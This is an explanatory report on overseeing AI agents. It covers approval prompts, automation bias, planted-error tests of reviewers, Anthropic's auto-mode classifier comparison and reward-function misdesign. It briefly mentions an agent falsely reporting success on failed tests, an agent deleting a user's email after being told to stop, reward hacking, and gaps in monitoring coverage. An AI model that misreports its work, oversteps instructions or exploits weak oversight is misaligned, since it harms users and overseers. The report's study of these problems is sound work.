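# Overseeing AI agents when human feedback is limited, slow and often wrong

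## Where people enter the oversight of an agent, and how they fall short

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as running commands, editing files or using websites. A person can read a basic chatbot's answer before doing anything with it, but an agent acts directly, and some of its actions, such as deleting a database or making a payment, are hard or impossible to undo. The usual safeguard is human oversight, which covers everything people do to set, judge, approve or stop what an agent does. An overseer is anyone who takes part in this, and a reviewer is an overseer who judges a particular action or result.

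Overseers have limited time and attention, respond slowly compared with software, and make mistakes. Psychologists and engineers studied these weaknesses in aviation and industrial plants long before AI agents existed, and much of the evidence still comes from that work.

### From design to use

Suppose a company wants a coding agent to repair its billing software, which makes some invoices a cent too high. Before the agent runs, an employee writes down its goal, which might be to find the cause of the wrong invoices and correct the code. The employee also writes down its permissions, which might allow it to edit the code and run the tests but forbid it to touch the live customer database. The employee has to foresee what could go wrong, but can do so only in part. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to work flexibly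 without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions and every failure in advance.

People also enter the oversight of an agent during training, in this example as reviewers who work for its developer. In reinforcement learning, a form of training, a system tries things out and shifts towards whatever scores higher. The scores come from a reward function, a rule that rates a trajectory, which is the sequence of situations and actions in one run. An agent might open a file, change a line, run the tests, read the result, and so on. A developer could write the rule by hand, for example by giving a full score whenever no test fails, but an agent could earn that score by deleting the failing tests.

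Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces the handwritten rule with one learned from people's judgements. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break it into these steps:

1. Reviewers look at examples of what the system does and give feedback, for instance by choosing the better of two runs.
2. The developer trains a second system, the reward model, to imitate those judgements, so that it can score runs that no person has looked at.
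3. The developer trains the agent to get high scores from the reward model.

Developers usually repeat the steps several times. The method is attractive because recognising good behaviour is often easier than demonstrating it or writing a rule for it. Its weakness is that the reward model learns to imitate reviewers' judgements, including their mistakes, and developers then train the agent to score well on that model.

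Once the agent is at work on the billing code, the programmer who uses it becomes its overseer. The software shows approval prompts, which let the programmer allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it, and the programmer can also stop the run. Mitchell and colleagues observe that this double role is awkward, because the same person is trying to get a job done and is also supposed to check each step and think through its consequences. The developer may later use the approvals in training. Mitchell and colleagues describe, but do not measure, the risk of a loop in which a tired person quickly approves a fluent plan, the developer counts the approval as a success, and further training yields output that is even easier to approve without careful checking.

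### Good enough decisions

Bounded rationality means deciding with limited time, knowledge and attention, and so settling for what seems good enough. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, the economist Herbert Simon (1978) contrasted it with the classical picture of choice. In that picture, a decision maker knows all the alternatives, can work out what follows from each, is certain how to value the results, and can compare them on a single scale. Real people have to search for alternatives and know the consequences only roughly. According to Simon, they form an aspiration for how good an option they should find and take the first one that meets it, which he called satisficing. With experience, aspirations rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce.

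Simon did not consider satisficing a character flaw. It lets people choose with a reasonable amount of calculation and very incomplete information, and he allowed that in the long run it might even equal optimal choice once the effort of searching is counted. A reviewer of the billing repair cannot examine every way the change might fail, so she reads until it looks right and then approves it. This is sensible for most changes, but it misses any fault past the point where she stopped reading.

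People also cope by replacing a broad goal with a subgoal they can observe and measure. Simon first noticed the problem behind this in Milwaukee in the 1930s, where two officials agreed on the aims of a recreation programme but still argued over its money. The public works administrator saw a playground as a physical facility, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children could play with adult guidance. Neither could calculate what an extra dollar would achieve if spent on the facility or on the guidance. In software, "the tests pass" is a subgoal of this type. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers who oversee coding agents tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, and to treat the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. Like the two Milwaukee officials, a security specialist and a product manager may also judge the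 same trajectory differently without either being careless.

### Slow answers

Several kinds of delay make human feedback slow. Reaction time is the time between a prompt or alarm appearing and the person first responding. Review time is how long the person needs to understand the case well enough to judge it. A third delay is the wait for consequences to appear, which the person can't shorten by working harder. In the billing company, the programmer might notice a prompt after twenty minutes, spend ten minutes reviewing the change, and learn only at the end of the month that refunds now come out wrong. A louder notification would shorten the reaction time but not the review time.

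Review is hard to speed up because an overseer must understand the situation before any single action makes sense. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm lacks that understanding and, if the matter is urgent, must decide with minimal information. If the process can safely wait several minutes, the operator can work out what is happening. Bainbridge concluded that only a reliable automatic response can handle failures that happen within seconds, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

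Consequences that appear late also cause problems in training. A reviewer who compares two versions of the billing repair on the day the agent finishes them has to predict how each will behave at the end of the month. If the prediction is wrong, the reward model will have been trained on it well before the first customer complains.

### Random and systematic error

Random errors vary from one judgement to the next and average out over many. If a reviewer comparing two runs clicks on the worse one by accident, a colleague, or the same reviewer tomorrow, would probably get it right. If each of three reviewers picks the better run eight times in ten, and their errors are independent, the majority picks it about nine times in ten.

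Collecting more votes does not remove a systematic error, because the error recurs in the same direction. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object by judging its attempts from flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move into the viewers' line of sight to the object instead of towards the object. The reviewers could not tell the difference from those images, so adding more reviewers with the same images would not have helped.

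It is not always obvious whether reviewers' errors are random or systematic. Boredom, time pressure and payment per example all tempt reviewers to cut corners, and Casper and colleagues point out that mistakes can be correlated across reviewers. Agreement among reviewers is therefore weak evidence that they are right. People told to pick text that met certain constraints, for example, could drift towards preferring evasive answers. Similarly, if every hurried reviewer of the billing repair checks only whether the tests pass, their haste produces a systematic error.

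### What automation does to the person watching it

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over one's own judgement, even when better information contradicts the recommendation. Researchers usually divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where people miss a problem because the system did not report it, and commission errors, where people follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite signs that it is wrong.

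In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested whether people miss events that a computer aid fails to announce and whether they follow its wrong instructions. In a simple flight simulation, 80 students tracked a target, watched gauges and reported waypoints on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students followed it 3.92 times on average, and nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

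The aided students still did better overall than the unaided students, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68, so the experiment does not support removing the aid. On average, the aided students guessed that the aid reported about 81 per cent of events, when it reported 94 per cent. People can evidently depend on a system they do not consider especially reliable. This casts some doubt on the value of the notices in commercial chatbots that remind users the system can make mistakes.

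Professionals are also susceptible to automation bias, even though they have more at stake than students in a laboratory. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and found that expertise, familiarity with AI and the effort of checking all play a role, alongside over-trust and limited attention. Earlier reviews that they summarise found more undue trust where the system's output was harder to verify, so people who check long trajectories may be especially at risk.

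*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people do not consult contrary evidence that is easily available, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. A programmer who never opens the test log shows the weak form. A programmer who reads about a failed test but approves the change because the agent recommends it shows the strong form, and making the log easier to find would not help.

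Attention also declines during long monitoring tasks. Bainbridge, drawing on Mackworth's studies of 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Plants therefore rely on automatic alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a log is a traditional answer, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour figure applies to quiet displays and does not transfer directly to a programmer who faces a stream of approval prompts, nearly all of them harmless. The programmer faces a related problem called approval fatigue, in which scrutiny declines as prompts accumulate.

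Bainbridge's main argument is that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Typically the operator must monitor the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation because something unusual has gone wrong. But manual skill fades without use, and so does the ability to recall knowledge of the process. The first people to monitor an automated plant could draw on years of manual work, but their successors would never have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

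The argument fits coding agents fairly well. A senior programmer who reviews an agent's work today learned by writing code, and a beginner who starts with agents may never get that practice. Mitchell and colleagues collect early evidence pointing this way, some of it from developers who report losing touch with the code they must review. Code reviewers often have more time than pilots, because a proposed change to the billing code, for example, can wait overnight. That may let them work out what is happening, but it does not restore a skill they have lost or never had.

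### Why people stay in the loop

Companies keep people in the loop despite all this because people hold the goals, much of the context, and the authority to decide. Goals are often unfinished when work begins. Simon argued that an employer who hires a secretary does not yet know which letters will need typing, and that the employment contract lets the employer decide later, once this is known. A company that hands work to an agent likewise needs someone who can say later what it wants. That person may also know things that are not in the code, such as a promise to a customer.

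Human authority over agents rests partly on law and partly on public acceptance. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to intervene and override. Bainbridge expected people to remain in high-risk systems for the sake of public acceptance, even where a machine was more efficient. Mitchell and colleagues argue against the claim that better-trained agents will make oversight unnecessary, because it relies on advances that nobody has yet demonstrated and because different users want conflicting things from the same flexible system. Their argument supports keeping human authority over agents, but it does not show that a person should approve each action.

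An international consensus from a meeting Singapore organised in May 2026 starts from the premise that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long, complex chains of actions. It calls for structured human decisions at defined intervention points, with more scrutiny for actions that are risky, sensitive or hard to reverse. Besides approval before an action, it provides for monitoring while the agent runs, review of work in batches, and oversight with the help of other AI systems. In the billing company, the agent might edit a test copy freely, while any change to live customer records needs a responsible employee's approval. Overseers can relax the approval requirements as the agent demonstrates reliability. However, the evidence of reliability includes the reviewers' own past decisions, so an agent whose reviewers miss its mistakes will appear more reliable than it is.

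## Measuring how often reviewers catch an agent's mistakes

Measuring how often reviewers catch an agent's mistakes requires knowing where the mistakes are, and in ordinary work nobody knows this. If the programmer at the billing company approves a harmful change and nothing breaks for a month, the approval looks normal in the log. The usual solution is the planted error, a known mistake that a tester puts into a reviewer's work in a way that can't cause harm. Testers use planted errors to measure the catch rate, the share of harmful or wrong actions that the reviewer stops. The catch rate has to be read together with the false alarm rate, the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer stops.

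### Why an approval rate is not enough

Companies can easily collect approval rates because their software logs every click. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. An excellent reviewer and a useless one could both have this approval rate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful. A careful reviewer who refuses all 10, plus 20 acceptable ones that looked odd, approves 97 per cent. So does a careless reviewer who refuses 30 acceptable prompts and approves all 10 harmful ones.

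If p is the share of actions that are harmful, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, then

refusal rate = p × c + (1 − p) × f.

The log gives only the left-hand side, so a company can't work out c without knowing p and f.

Trends in approval have the same problem. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code changes proposed by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period, and the typical agent change did not get smaller, so easier work doesn't obviously explain the rise. The paper attributes the pattern to habituation, which is plausible, but the reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent. The size of a change is also a crude measure of its difficulty.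 Planting errors in the changes could settle the question, because a reviewer who approves more out of habit will miss more of them.

### How to run a planted-error test

A company could test its reviewers as follows:

1. Define the mistakes that matter. "Bad code" is too vague, while "a command that deletes customer records" or "a change that miscalculates refunds" can be tested.
2. Plant them harmlessly. The tester can change the text of an approval prompt, or put a faulty change in a copy of the code, so that nothing dangerous runs whatever the reviewer clicks. The planted error should look like the agent's normal work.
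3. Record the reviewer's decisions on acceptable actions too. Otherwise a reviewer who refuses everything gets a perfect score.
4. Decide beforehand what counts as a catch. A reviewer may notice a fault without understanding it, or understand it and fail to get it fixed.
5. Record the kind of mistake, the number of prompts the reviewer had already seen, and the reviewer's experience, and report the results separately for each.

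The first step matters because people who are careful with one kind of check can be careless with another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. A company that plants faults only in code would therefore learn little about how well its staff check commands. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, likewise argue that a measure of checking ability should be tied to a specific detection task, because counting reviewers does not show that any of them can do it.

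*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows why the definition of a catch needs care. The researchers gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning one that the automatic checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. One of the defects was in a billing task, where the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing the code on a cancelled charge would not reveal this, but testing it on a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

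Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 per cent. In 65 of the 71 cases the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic check, but in only 40 did the participant examine a risk specific to the task. In 35 of those 40 cases the checking produced evidence of the defect. Participants recognised it in 30 cases and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed the other two of the 28 by different routes. A company that counted any extra check as proof of oversight would have reported a rate above 90 per cent.

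Asking the reviewers how confident they were would not have helped much either. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, found a similar pattern among students using a code completion tool with built-in attention checks. Students who spent longer looking at suggestions did better on the checks, and those who accepted more suggestions did worse. Tracking review time could help a company notice hasty review between tests, but a reviewer can also spend a long time looking at the wrong thing.

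### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published a planted-error experiment on approval prompts in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

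The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic compared this with its auto mode, in which a classifier (an automated filter) checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

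These figures come from a sample, so they have a margin of error. For a catch rate p measured on n planted errors, the usual 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.136 and n = 1,053, the margin of error is about 2.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 11.5 to 15.7 per cent. For the classifier, it runs from about 87 to 91 per cent. The gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Both intervals assume that the cases are independent, but Anthropic did not report how many different commands it used. If it used only a handful, the classifier's 1,053 results would amount to far fewer separate tests.

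The decline during sessions is less certain than the overall rate. Anthropic did not report how many testers were in the group that had seen 50 or more prompts. If there were 100, five catches would be consistent with a true rate of about 2 to 11 per cent. Testers who clicked through that many prompts may also have been quicker and less careful from the start, which would explain part of the drop. The decline is still consistent with approval fatigue.

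### How many planted errors a company needs

A company can turn the formula around to plan its own test. To estimate a catch rate to within a margin m, it needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m².

If a team expects reviewers to catch about 80 per cent of mistakes and wants to measure that rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, it needs 3.84 × 0.16/0.0025, or about 246 planted errors. It needs about four times as many, or 984, to halve the margin or to measure four kinds of mistake separately to within 5 points each.

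If one prompt in 100 is a plant, 246 plants require 24,600 prompts, which would take a small team of ten programmers about five weeks at 100 prompts each per day. The result would be a fairly good estimate for those ten people but a less reliable one for the next person the company hires, because repeated decisions by one reviewer are not independent. The study by Dissanayake and colleagues had only 71 cases. Treating them as independent gives an interval from about 28 to 51 per cent, which is enough to show that participants missed many defects but too wide to compare two similar teams.

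Showing that a check almost never fails is harder still. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 86 per cent would still catch 20 planted errors out of 20 about one time in twenty. To be 95 per cent confident that the catch rate is at least 99 per cent, a company needs the reviewer to catch about 300 planted errors in a row.

### How far the result applies to ordinary work

Anthropic's testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than a programmer whose own database is exposed. One participant in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues said the tasks felt low stakes and so did not seem to need as much effort. But Anthropic's testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Nobody can tell from the published results which effect was larger, so 13.6 per cent is not a good estimate of the catch rate at any particular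 company.

A more serious gap is that Anthropic did not report the false alarm rate for the testers, or for the classifier in the same experiment. If testers also refused around 13.6 per cent of harmless prompts, their refusals would show no ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones, whereas a rate of 1 per cent would show that they could sometimes tell the difference. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation of auto mode, cites earlier Anthropic figures for real traffic, in which the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of acceptable actions and missed 17 per cent of those it should have blocked. This suggests that the classifier does not achieve its catch rate by blocking nearly everything, but the figures come from different data.

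Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. The company chose the comparison and which results to publish, though that doesn't make the counts wrong. It supported the experiment with data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. These data have the advantage of coming from real work, but users were not assigned to a mode at random, so differences between users or tasks could account for some of the gap. In addition, an AI model graded the harm, and the figures cover only flagged sessions.

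Simon Willison, a programmer who often writes about the security of coding agents, readily accepted the main conclusion. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour, and pointed out that the classifier still let 11 per cent of the commands through. But he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

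I would treat the experiment as good evidence that people who click through a series of prompts can miss most clearly dangerous commands.

 It is weaker evidence about how well they tell dangerous commands from safe ones, or about how they would do on less obvious mistakes.

### Why the kind of mistake matters

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, analyses about 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players missed 11.7 per cent of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes the whole file system, but 35 per cent of commands that reached beyond the task, such as reading stored passwords. They did worst on a command that runs a script with a familiar name, approving it 64.7 per cent of the time, although they could see in the log just above the prompt that the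 script sent data to an outside server.

The game also recorded false alarms, in which players blocked safe commands. About 35 per cent of players caught every threat, but only 21 per cent did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players blocked one routine command, which clears old build files, 45 per cent of the time. The players were self-selected and under artificial time pressure, so the differences between commands are more informative than the overall rates.

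Reviewers cannot see some mistakes from the approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effects on the user's files. A tester should therefore record whether the reviewer could have seen the mistake. If not, a miss suggests a problem with the interface, and telling the reviewer to concentrate will not help.

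Classifiers need the same breakdown. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on requests where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system missed 115 of 142 actions that went too far (81 per cent) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. The test used an older version and deliberately difficult cases, and it did not include human reviewers, so it does not overturn Anthropic's comparison. But it shows that a catch rate of 89 per cent on clearly dangerous commands cannot be assumed for ambiguous ones.

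### Why rare mistakes are easier to miss

Airport security services use planted errors in everyday work. Software occasionally adds a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. One reason for doing this is that people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Researchers in airport screening and radiology call this the prevalence effect.

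Fatigue is only part of the explanation, because the catch rate also depends on how suspicious an action must look before the reviewer refuses it. In signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, this level of suspicion is the reviewer's threshold. Harmful actions look more suspicious on average, but some look less suspicious than some harmless ones, so lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions and also causes more false alarms. In a numerical example by Gan and Gan, accepting a false alarm rate of 20 per cent instead of 5 per cent raises the catch rate from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent, although the reviewer is no better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

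When harmful actions are rare, most suspicious-looking actions are harmless, and a sensible reviewer raises the threshold. If d is the distance between the average impressions of harmful and acceptable actions, in standard deviations, and a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

t = d/2 + ln[(1 − p)/(k × p)]/d,

measured from the average acceptable action. The following table applies this to a fairly skilled reviewer, with d = 2 and k = 10.

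| Share of actions that are harmful | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 96% | 42% |
| 1 in 100 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally skilled and alert in every row. The catch rate also depends on the stakes. If a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the same reviewer should catch 84 per cent of harmful actions even when only one action in 1,000 is harmful, but would also refuse 16 per cent of acceptable ones.

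In the game, about a third of the commands were threats, and players missed about a third of those threats. In Anthropic's experiment, each tester saw one planted command, and 86 per cent approved it. The higher miss rate in Anthropic's experiment fits the model, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of rarity, because the players knew they were looking for threats and the commands were different.

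Reviewers may also catch more mistakes soon after seeing a failure. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so this is only suggestive. Participants also improved from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their results, although practice may explain some of that.

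Planting errors often tends to make reviewers more alert, which is useful in itself but inflates the measured catch rate. A company should report how often it plants errors, and should not assume that reviewers catch mistakes at the same rate in teams where it plants none.

### Testing the whole arrangement

Reviewers can only catch mistakes in the work that reaches them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work a week, and that people review about 50 of these. Even perfect reviewers would therefore miss any mistakes in nearly all the flagged transcripts. To measure how well the whole system catches mistakes, a tester has to plant errors in the work before the monitors screen it and count how many the monitors or the reviewers stop.

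Testing reviewers without their automated aids is also worthwhile. Gan and Gan model an organisation that lets its reviewers' skills lapse because its automated checker works well. The organisation detects 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5 per cent when the checker first fails. With a less informative checker, the organisation keeps its reviewers in practice and detects 86.8 per cent of errors while the checker works and 75 per cent when it first fails. These figures are illustrative, but Gan and Gan also cite an observational study of colonoscopy. Doctors working without AI found growths (adenomas) in 28.4 per cent of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study could not separate lost skill from changes in effort or patients.

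US nuclear regulations already require similar tests. Licensed reactor operators must practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary, and pass an annual operating test. Because operators know when they are being tested, these exercises show whether they can handle a fault but not whether they would notice one during ordinary work, which unannounced planted errors can test.

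## Writing goals and permissions in advance

Some harmful actions that reach a reviewer result from what a person wrote before the agent started. The goal may reward the wrong behaviour, or a permission may allow far more than its author intended. Designers cannot foresee every situation, they test a goal on only a few cases, and they often adjust it until one particular system behaves well. The evidence is clearest for reward functions, because anyone can calculate which behaviour a formula favours.

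### A driving reward that favours risk over waiting

Suppose a self-driving car has to turn left across a busy junction. In 2018, Isele and colleagues published a reward function that adds 1 point when the car gets across, subtracts 10 for a collision, and subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds that pass. The weights look sensible, since the penalty for a crash is ten times the reward for a successful turn.

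Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, assume that the turn takes four seconds, or 20 time steps. A successful turn then scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and a crash halfway through scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. Now suppose there is a tight gap in the traffic immediately and a safe one in eight seconds. Waiting and then turning takes 60 time steps and scores 0.4. If q is the chance of crashing in the tight gap, going immediately scores on average

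0.8 × (1 − q) − 10.1 × q = 0.8 − 10.9 × q.

This is more than 0.4 when q is below about 3.7 per cent. A car that crashed in one in 50 turns would average 0.58, so training would favour it over a car that waited eight seconds.

If the designer wanted the car to take the tight gap only when the risk was below one in a million, the collision penalty would have to be about 400,000 instead of 10. If the penalty is that large during training, a system that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the full penalty in the official goal but starting training with a smaller one and gradually raising it.

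### Errors in published driving rewards

Isele's reward function was among the more cautious that Knox and colleagues examined. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely, writing to the researchers for details that the papers left out. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the scores of a car that reaches its destination, a car that crashes halfway there, and a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than have it crash, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score. The following table shows four of the nine.

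| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Reach destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Motorway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Junction (Isele's reward) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Crowded street | −516 | −120 | −31 |

The city reward gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts only 0.00002 for a total wreck. The car in the example earns 500 points before it crashes and loses almost none of them for the crash.

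Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before its average score fell below that of a parked car. Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, it could crash about once per kilometre, which they estimate is 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers crash in the United States. The calculations rely on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, where crashes matter less. But different assumptions are unlikely to eliminate such a large difference.

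Many of the errors came from rewarding how a car drives instead of what the drive achieves. This is called reward shaping, and designers use it because a system learns slowly if it is rewarded only at the end of a journey. At least 13 of the 19 papers used it, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best behaviour unchanged, but none of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed such a guarantee.

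Rewarding results is also difficult. Suppose a designer scores a taxi service by the average share of each route it completes. A service that always drops passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Most passengers would prefer the second service. An accurate score would have to reflect what each passenger loses by being dropped in the wrong place, which the designer usually does not know.

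### What happens when experts use trial and error

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions. All eight had tried out a reward function, watched how the system behaved, and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, AAAI 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 per cent had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

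The researchers then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to teach an agent a simple task. The agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and had to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and a score for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving one point whenever the agent was not hungry, and nothing otherwise, would have worked, but 97 per cent of participants added some shaping.

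When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 submitted reward functions encoded the task correctly. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did, and the other 16 made some other behaviour optimal. Most participants had ranked the four conditions from worst to best without considering how points would add up over 200 steps. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best strategy under these scores is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking sounds reasonable. The agent collects 0.3 points on most steps by staying there, while walking to the food risks becoming thirsty on the way.

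Participants also fitted their reward functions too closely to the system they were using. Of the 22 who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had discarded one that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward function that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms and submitted another that scored 1,031 with it. The 68 per cent figure may be somewhat high, because a participant counted as overfitting if any earlier attempt beat the final one with any of the three algorithms.

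A separate computer experiment supports this conclusion. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them performed, then changed how heavily the learning algorithm discounted later rewards and ranked them again. Correlations between the old and new rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean an identical order. Both experiments used the same toy world, and most participants were students, so the error rates do not transfer to professional teams. But it is worrying that so many people with relevant training got four numbers wrong. A real driving reward has more parts and no simple correct answer to compare it with.

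### Goals for language-model agents

Language models can now do the trial and error themselves. They write a reward function as code, train a system on it, look at the results and revise the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods and tested 30 design choices, and only four of the choices clearly helped. Two of the researchers also watched recordings of the trained systems, because a high benchmark score does not prove that a robot did the task as intended. One simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

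In tasks with humanoid robots, nine of 67 trained systems earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and two raters from the research team judged the movement of all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple scripts that earned comparable scores by hopping backwards or rocking in place, which indicates that the benchmark's reward function was at fault, not just the training. Two raters are a small panel, but a robot rocking in place is easy to tell from one that is walking.

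Most people who use agents write goals in ordinary language and leave things out. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study in which annotators who had to convey a complete set of instructions through a chat window did so only 34 per cent of the time. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested what models do when a prompt omits a requirement, using 60 plausible requirements across three tasks. Models often guessed the missing requirement, but they did so inconsistently, and the guesses were more likely to fail after a model update. A company's instructions could therefore stop working even though nobody has changed them.

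Writing everything down is only a partial solution. The same paper found that putting all the requirements into one prompt reduced performance. People also revise their criteria as they see results. The employee at the billing company has to decide which requirements the agent is likely to guess and which are too important to leave out, such as never changing an invoice that a customer has already paid.

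Developers often put standing instructions in a rules file, which a coding agent reads when it starts work. The benefits seem modest. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites research in which files written by people improved agents' success rates marginally, and automatically generated files did not improve them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gave four coding agents a 278-word rules file. The file changed three agents' scores by less than 2.5 points. With the file, the fourth agent reported that it had finished although it failed most of the hidden tests.

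The same experiment also tested whether the rules kept agents from crossing boundaries such as limits on network access. The results were inconclusive because agents rarely tried to cross the boundaries in any condition, and a script error left most of them enforced in some groups but not in others. Agents can also ignore written rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent then began deleting her email and continued when she told it to stop.

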